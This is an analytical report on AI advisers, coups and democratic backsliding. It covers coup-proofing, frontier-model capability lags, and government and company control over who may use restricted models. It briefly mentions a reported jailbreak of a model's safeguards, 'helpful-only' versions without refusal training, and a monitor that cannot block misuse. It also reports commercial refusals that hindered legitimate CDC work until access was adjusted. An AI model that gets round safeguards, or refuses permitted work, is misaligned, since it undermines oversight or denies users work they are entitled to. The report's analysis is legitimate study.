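Rulers who fear their own armies often practise coup-proofing, which means making the armed forces less willing or less able to remove them. They may raise officers' pay, replace commanders or set up rival forces. An AI adviser to a ruler would probably consider all of these.

The LSE students describe how governments keep officers loyal with higher wages and bigger defence budgets until an economic downturn makes the payments unaffordable, just as the officers' grievances are growing. They found that the military's influence in government is by far the strongest predictor of a coup, so a ruler who rewards officers with political power may be making one more likely.

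Sudduth argues in *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival* that leaders become less likely to start coup-proofing as the risk of a coup rises. One likely reason is that officers who are about to lose their posts have a motive to strike first, and they are best able to do so when the ruler is weak. If Sudduth is right, a purge is poor evidence that the ruler had discovered a serious plot, since he may have purged his officers because he felt safe enough to do it.

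Rival security forces, such as a presidential guard outside the army's chain of command, can both prevent coups and provoke them. Plotters have to defeat or win over one more armed group, and they have a harder time persuading everyone that the coup has already succeeded. But the army may resent losing money and status to the new force. Comparative research by the political scientist Erica De Bruin suggests that such forces make coups more likely to fail, but that creating a new one makes an attempt more likely. The guard can also become a threat itself. Cebotari and colleagues mention that the coup in Niger in July 2023 was reportedly set off by the dismissal of the head of the presidential guard.

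Coup-proofing poses a further difficulty for a democracy because it protects the person in office. A president planning an executive coup would also want a force that answers only to him. The duty judge and the rule on where parliament can meet protect the constitution against both plotters and the president. A parliamentary committee and a president could therefore ask equally good advisers how to prevent a coup and get very different recommendations.

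### When the plotter runs the warning system

False alarms are useful to an incumbent who wants an excuse for arrests. Powell and Thyne left 167 events from earlier lists out of their coup data because nobody had openly tried to take power, and most of these were plots and rumours. In October 2000, for instance, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and it is unclear whether they would have attempted a coup.

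A forecast made in good faith can still make an invented plot more believable. When Mali's military government alleged a plot, some observers thought the allegations helped its leader, Assimi Goïta, consolidate his authority, according to IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict. The forecasting project CoupCast rated Mali's risk as significant at the time, but it based that rating on factors such as past coups and economic trouble, which could not show whether this plot existed.

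A system that screens individuals would supply excuses for removing them faster. Suppose the president's office runs a detector every month on 200 senior officers, all loyal, and each has a 5% chance of being falsely flagged. It would flag about ten officers a month. If the errors were independent, about 92 of the 200 would have been flagged at least once by the end of the year. A president who wanted to remove a particular general would then have about a 46% chance of finding an alarm on file against him.

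In an executive coup, the office that runs the warning system may itself be part of the plot. South Korea's Defense Counterintelligence Command could gather intelligence on military personnel, a power that any office looking for disloyal officers would need. The Korea Times (2026) reports that those in power had often misused it to collect information on political opponents because the command's authority was not properly checked. During Yoon's attempt at martial law, the command sent military staff to the National Election Commission, which ran the vote, to investigate far-right groups' claims of election fraud. It also supported plans to detain politicians. Its chief, Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung, received the 18-year sentence, the longest of the five.

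There may have been warning signs. Asia News Network's *South Korea’s Defence Counterintelligence Command to disband after 49 years* quotes a lawmaker, Park Sun-won, who says the unit had revived 12 of 47 functions that earlier reforms abolished. Park belongs to the party that opposed Yoon, but a parliamentary adviser could have checked such a claim against the unit's regulations and budget before December 2024.

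In August 2026 the government dissolved the command and divided its main functions among separate organisations, according to The Korea Times' *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters* (2026). A future president would need help from several offices to do what the command alone did for Yoon. The plan also includes a civilian compliance committee, but Herald Business reports that it will sit under the defence minister. This is a weakness if the minister is loyal to a president who is breaking the law.

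### A defence outside the executive

An opposition party, a newspaper or a university could run much of the defence against backsliding without the executive's help, because its AI adviser would mostly need public documents. Officers planning a military coup leave far less public evidence. Finding them usually takes informants, personnel files or intercepted messages, which the executive controls in most countries.

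The executive would probably still collect the evidence of military plots, but others would need the right to see it before anyone acted on it. A legislature could give that right to a committee that has its own technical staff, a budget the president cannot cut, and opposition members with real power. The committee's AI adviser could re-examine the raw reports, because a summary from the security service might leave out evidence that pointed to an innocent explanation.

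The rules must also specify who receives a warning. A president who receives it first can suppress a warning about himself and publicise one about his rivals. Sending it simultaneously to the speaker, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice makes both harder, but then more people could leak the warning and alert real plotters, or could be plotters themselves.

Courts are poorly placed to run a detector, because they may later have to try the people it names. They can require evidence beyond its alarm before approving an arrest or search, and they can let the accused officer's lawyers examine how it works. *From martial law to democratic renewal in South Korea* (Yeo and Foreman, 2026) credits independent judicial responses with helping to stabilise the country after Yoon's attempt. To respond as independently when a government presents an AI system's conclusions as evidence, judges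 would need experts whom the government had not chosen.

Civil society groups can track the accuracy of an AI adviser's coup warnings. When only 2% of alarms are real, even an excellent system will look wrong nearly every time it raises one, so the public can judge it only by a long record of forecasts written down in advance. Bright Line Watch, which surveys specialists on American democracy, already collects forecasts from experts by asking them to estimate the chances of specific events, such as a disputed election leading to more than ten deaths. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares the estimates for 82 of these events with what happened. The same method would work for an AI adviser's warnings if its operators published them or at least filed them with a court.

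Independent forecasting also needs steady money and a willingness to name countries. Cebotari and colleagues withheld their results for countries with a high predicted risk but no coup, because of the sensitivity of those results. The CIA funded Beger and colleagues' research through a government task force. The nonprofit One Earth Future produced CoupCast and a monthly dataset on the world's leaders, but its director came to doubt that the forecasts could have much effect on policy. The original public estimates end in August 2021, after which the project moved to one university and then to another. If the invented republic's only independent warning system depended on a single donor, the president might be able to avoid its scrutiny by waiting for the grant to run out.

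## How far internal and restricted models are ahead of public ones

Suppose the president of the invented republic has a private arrangement with an AI company, while the coalition pays for that company's public model. His lead then depends on how far the company's internal models are ahead of the ones it sells, which nobody outside the company can measure directly. Researchers have measured a related lead, the one that the best closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters, have over open-weight models. Their results give a rough idea of how quickly rivals catch up and how much the answer depends on the method.

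### Months and points

The capability lag is the leader's lead in months. The capability gap is how much better the leader's model is than the rival's on a given day, measured in points on an index.

Both measurements need a common scale for models that took different tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this purpose from the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the method to chess ratings: every model gets a single number for its capability, and every benchmark gets one for its difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

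score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three numbers together from the test results. It sets the scale so that it rates Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A model gets a rating only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%.

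The slope determines how much a lead of a few points matters. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, are equally difficult on this scale. But a model must gain about 35 points on the scale to raise its WeirdML score from 20% to 80%, and only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag rises to six months if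 the open-weight model must have the higher score outright. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The choice of rule matters for Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and scored 153.5. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, but the looser rule might treat them as level because the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap so much. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, nearly 8 points higher than Kimi K2.6.

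### Estimates for open-weight models

Other groups have made similar comparisons. Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures how long a task, in hours of human work, a model can complete half the time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI limited to cybersecurity, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

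| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity skill of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity skill | 4 to 7 months |
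| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity skill of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The lag also changes from day to day. Raschka calculates that when Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind the first public closed model with the same score. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

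Past trends have been a poor guide to how far open models will lag behind closed ones. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend in another Artificial Analysis index and forecast that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka reports a lag of 93 days for that date. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that forecast has the same weakness as Dborin's, because it also assumes that a trend will continue.

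### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Anyone can train a model on a public benchmark's questions, or on very similar ones. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot easily see. The most likely reason is that developers of open-weight models work harder to raise their public scores.

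Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's public models. CAISI measured its score at 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, compared with 87% for Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a coding test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private coding test.

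Some of the longer lag on private tests may be an artefact. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. The longer figure is still probably the better guide for the coalition, because a constitutional crisis is a new problem and no developer can have trained a model on the answers.

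How far open-weight models lag may also depend on the kind of skill. On AISI's 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. If the difference is real, open-weight models may be further behind at long plans, such as a plan to keep a president in office, than at single steps.

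### How long a restricted model keeps its lead

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and offered it only to approved organisations that protect important software. CAISI later compared it with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public the same month, and with GLM-5.2. CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

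| Test | Mythos Preview (restricted) | GPT-5.5 (public) | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on a browser engine | 57% | 41% | 21% |
| Hacking puzzles | 66% | 71% | 39% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 80% | 78% | 42% |
| Science olympiad problems | 83% | 79% | 75% |

Mythos Preview was far ahead of the public model at building attacks, but close to it on the other three tests. A restricted model can therefore give its users a big advantage in one skill and almost none in others.

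Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend on a cybersecurity index built from about fifteen benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models was shorter. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model could also build complete attacks on its own, about five months after the Mythos announcement. They wrote this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and they describe a similar kind of ability rather than an equal score.

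GLM-5.3 began as a restricted model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai was giving it only to selected security partners. By 17 September CAISI was assessing it as an open-weight model, so the restriction ended within about a month of that report.

A more direct comparison also gives a lag of five months between closed and open-weight models. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open-weight model from November matches a closed one from June on three simulated networks. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held since July, while open-weight models have become much more capable.

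### What outsiders can learn about internal models

Researchers usually get a new model first, trying out versions of it during training. Other staff then use it in their work, approved outsiders may get it next, and the public gets it last. At OpenAI, a model has to pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and then to release. As a result, a few researchers may have a model weeks before their colleagues, who may have it months before the company's customers.

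The few dates that companies have given suggest that internal models have been months ahead of public ones, but they don't establish how many months or show what companies do now. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions, in June and October 2024, and he did not make clear which he meant, so the time from training to release could have been anywhere from two to nine months.

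Each release shows the minimum lead its developer had over public models. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the ECI, behind two other models that tied for first (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic had to finish and test Fable 5.2 before selling it, so for some time its staff had a better model than any Epoch AI had rated, though by less than 8 points. They may also have had a stronger model that the company had not released.

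Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind, dated May 2026 and marked as unreleased. The system has no score on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) because outsiders lack enough test results. The company that owns such a system can calculate a score itself. Anthropic applied a version of Epoch AI's method, with internal benchmarks added, to Mythos Preview, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

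This hidden period also makes public estimates of lag too short. Suppose a company's staff start using a model in January, the company releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. Researchers would report a four-month lag, although the staff had a seven-month lead. Raschka acknowledges that companies' private models may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier.

A system card, the report on a model's tests that a company publishes at release, can help if it gives the date when staff first used the model. It would not cover models that the company never released. Outsiders would also need to know who had used the model, for what purposes, and whether they had a version without the usual safeguards. These facts matter most to the coalition in the invented republic, because a model that the company's engineers use to write code doesn't help the president unless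 an executive lets his office use it, which would give him a large lead.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

As Cotra points out, a lead of the same few months means a larger gap if AI research speeds up. The gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress:

gap = lag × points gained per month

Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points and average lag of four months imply progress of 2 points a month. If progress becomes three times faster, the same four-month lag will mean a gap of 24 points. The table uses invented starting scores to show how the gap would widen if the leader sped up first and the follower repeated every step four months later.

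| Months since the leader speeded up | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 162 | 8 |
| 1 | 176 | 164 | 12 |
| 2 | 182 | 166 | 16 |
| 3 | 188 | 168 | 20 |
| 4 | 194 | 170 | 24 |

After four months the follower speeds up too, and the gap stays at 24 points. To return the gap to 8 points, the follower would have to cut its lag to about 40 days.

The ECI formula gives a rough estimate of how much a lead in ECI points would raise benchmark scores. If the follower scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, a leader 8 points ahead should score 65%, and one 24 points ahead should score 87%. If the follower scores 50% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, those leaders should score 84% and 99%.

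The length of task a model can handle changes more sharply. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of this length when the index was launched. At that rate, a model 8 points ahead could handle tasks three times as long, and one 24 points ahead could handle tasks 28 times as long. The advantage is much smaller on Mozilla's figures, which imply that a lag of 4.4 months makes tasks only 1.74 times as long. Tripling the speed of progress would raise that to about 5 times.

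Internal access adds to the lag. Suppose the president's office uses an internal model three months ahead of the coalition's public one, while a small party uses an open-weight model four months behind the public one. If models improve by 2 points a month, the president's model is 6 points ahead of the coalition's and 14 ahead of the small party's. If they improve three times as fast, those leads are 18 and 42 points, even though the lags in months are the same.

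There is only weak evidence that such a speed-up has begun. Bogaart and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 scored higher than an earlier trend would have predicted, but one model is not enough to establish a new trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect rapid accelerations, such as might occur if AI systems took over AI research. But an index of public models would detect an acceleration late. If a company used its new models internally for six months before selling them, the gap could triple before outsiders had any scores to examine.

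### What shortens and lengthens a lag

The cheapest way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions distillation and talent as possible ways for Chinese and open-weight developers to compete with the leaders.

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so it copies only the abilities those answers show. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 was significantly worse at cybersecurity than the newest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this. One plausible reason is that American companies block many requests for help with hacking, which would leave a copier with few good answers to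 learn from.

Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, which most competitors lack if the model is restricted or internal. The coalition could see the decrees the president issued on his adviser's recommendation, but not the hundreds of plans the adviser had rejected, which would be far more useful for training a rival adviser. So distillation may keep open-weight models within a few months of public ones without reducing the lead of internal models.

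Published methods help a follower more broadly, because the follower can skip the experiments that failed. Consistent with this, Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 about six months after it, and Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest it used about a tenth of the training computation. People who change employers can also bring knowledge of unpublished methods. This is one of the few routes that work against an internal lead, since an engineer who has built a secret model knows a good deal about how to build another. Confidentiality agreements slow this route, which also depends on someone choosing to leave.

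A shortage of chips can make public models lag further behind. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, where most of the leading open-weight developers are based. Forethought argues that a company could also extend its lead by automating AI research first.

Delaying a model's release extends the period in which only insiders have it. Axios noted in August that some American companies were slowing releases because of security risks. In June the US government was still debating how best to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Such delays give defenders time to prepare, but they also prolong the insiders' lead because competitors must wait longer to start learning from the model's answers.

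### Whether these measures track political skill

None of these estimates is based on tests of political strategy. The benchmarks in CAISI's assessment of general ability cover cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cybersecurity results. Epoch AI designed the ECI, like an IQ test, to measure a broad ability useful for many tasks, and says a specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

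General ability probably helps with political advice, which involves reading statutes, comparing plans and drafting documents, but nobody has estimated how much each extra point of ability improves political results. An 8-point lead gains the president little if those results depend on general ability as weakly as WeirdML scores do, and a great deal if they depend on it as strongly as ARC-AGI scores do.

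Results from games are slightly more relevant, and they are mixed. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But in July Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI systems had trouble learning from experience in a complex board game. A political adviser would need to learn this way because its opponents would change their behaviour after every move. Both games also have fixed rules, and neither includes supporters who could change sides, as a general might in a real struggle for power.

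A better test would use human teams in a simulated crisis such as the disputed election. One team would get a new model as its adviser and the other a model from four months earlier, and the teams would then swap sides to cancel out any advantage in the starting position. If the newer model's team won 60% of the games, it would take about 200 games to be fairly sure this was not luck. The result would also allow a rough forecast for larger leads, because the difference form of the contest success function has the same shape as the ECI formula. If a lead of 8 points produced a 60% chance of winning, a lead of 24 points would produce about 77%.

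## Who decides which people may use the strongest models

Even if a company's newest model is months ahead, the president of the invented republic gains nothing from it unless somebody lets his office use it. In the United States, company executives usually decide who can use their models. In June 2026, a cabinet member overruled them by letter.

### Tiers of access, from the inside out

The groups get a new model one after another, and each may get a different version. The table lists the groups in the usual order, with some of Anthropic's products as examples.

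| Who | What they can use | Who lets them in | Who can shut them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and researchers | Unreleased models, including versions with few refusals | The company's management | Management or the government |
| Approved partners | Claude Mythos 5.2, with weaker limits on hacking | Anthropic, which consults the US government on the riskiest work | Anthropic or the government |
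| Government agencies | Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work | Anthropic and the agency, by contract | Anthropic, the agency or its superiors |
| Paying customers | Claude Fable 5.2, with full safeguards | Anthropic, if they accept its terms | Anthropic or the government |
| The public | Free services and open-weight models | The developers | The developer of a free service, but nobody once a model's weights are public |

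The versions differ mainly in their safeguards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs automated safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. A company can produce a version with fewer refusals by weakening any of these layers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. The "helpful-only" versions that some employees can use also lack the training to refuse harmful requests.

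Refusals can hinder even legitimate users. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged more suitable access. A public model might also refuse to plan an unlawful decree for a president. A helpful-only version would give him the plan, while the coalition, using the public version of the same model, might struggle to get even an analysis of how such a decree would work.

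### From Project Glasswing to the June order

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that selected organisations could use Mythos Preview to fix important software before attackers had similar tools. The first members included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic set the security criteria for joining. The project began with about 50 organisations, and in June Anthropic announced it would add around 150 more (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). By then the members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

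On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in a recent test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows. OpenAI similarly gave unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

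The order gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that consisted of asking the model to read a particular piece of code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's account was that officials acted after Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaks and Anthropic, in their view, failed to respond seriously. Amazon was one of the first Glasswing members, so it already had the restricted model when it raised the concerns that led to an order taking the public model away from everyone.

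### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department issued the order under its power over exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order was an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

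The department cited two legal provisions. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, although the order covered foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but the firm knows of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

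More basically, it is unclear whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its parameters or code. A Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. Showing a foreigner the human-readable source code can count as an export, but handing over the version that a computer runs does not, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model by distillation. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing seems "novel and uncertain".

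The decision to issue the order also involved few people. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress had already asked who would decide whether to restore access, on what criteria and by when (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

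That lawsuit came 11 days after the order. In the invented republic, a similar order could deprive the coalition of its adviser for the entire ten-day crisis, even if a court later ruled the order illegal. The order would not have to mention the coalition, or even the republic's citizens. The American order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic's American customers lost access too.

### The approved list and the return of wider access

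On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved organisations, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Anthropic's foreign employees also got their access back, but Fable 5 stayed blocked.

Lutnick based his decision on "diversion risks", roughly the danger that the model would reach people who should not have it. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Axios, which saw the letter, reported no criteria for getting onto the list and no way for organisations left off it to appeal.

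The same day, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without needing an order. It limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). For at least a few days, the government was restricting the newest models of two of the three leading American companies. This weakens the argument that competition would protect the coalition, because the same government can restrict competing companies. The coalition could still have taken advice from older models such as GPT-5.5, which remained on sale.

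On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls completely, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic had also promised to work with officials on standards for releasing the two models. The controls lasted 18 days, and the dispute left the government with more influence over future releases.

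### Who may use Mythos 5.2 now

Access to Mythos is still restricted, but Anthropic now decides most applications itself under published rules. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access on 6 October, which now include Mythos 5.2. The details in the table come from the company's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who it is for | Approved users | Target for a decision |
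|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure and individual researchers | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

An individual researcher needs a paid plan, a government-issued photo ID and a description of the security work. For the higher tiers, an organisation also has to show, for example, that it carries out background checks and controls its staff's devices. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the guide describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion"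 if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Since 30 November, verified security teams in the US public sector have also been able to use Mythos 5.2 on a government version of Amazon's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Organisations doing biomedical research can apply through a separate programme.

Access for foreign governments is less certain. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But in September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. If the report is right, even a close ally's safety testers cannot count on early access to each new model.

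If the invented republic had the same programme, the coalition's security staff could apply for Defense Access and use Mythos to protect the party's computers. The programme relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards and prohibits election interference in every tier, so it would not give them a less restricted political adviser. For political planning, the coalition could use Fable, which is the same underlying model as Mythos.

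### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

By the time of the June order on who could use a model, Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, about what an approved user could do with one.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Claude Gov, which the Department of Defense began using in March 2025, had fewer restrictions than the commercial version and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to drop its remaining restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing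 surveillance law had not anticipated what AI made possible.

On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, cutting it off from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. He said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

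Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then, the government had largely abandoned its main security argument, that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery. The judge pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat.

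On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way by two votes to one. It was reviewing the designation under the second law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchases. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same court had refused to suspend the designation in April, reasoning that keeping judges out of military purchasing during an active conflict mattered more than the harm to one company, the news site MeriTalk reported.

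The two rulings take very different views of the government's conduct, but both can stand because they concern different laws. Together they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and supply chain, but the wider ban, which covered other agencies and contractors' unrelated business, is unlawful. Neither ruling is necessarily final. Axios expected the government to appeal the August decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the judges will probably agree to a rehearing because the court has reversed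 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

### Who sets the terms of use

Anthropic could refuse two uses before delivery, even to a customer as powerful as the Pentagon, but it had much less control afterward. The district court found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use were purely contractual, since the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used its models. Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitoring system cannot block anything.

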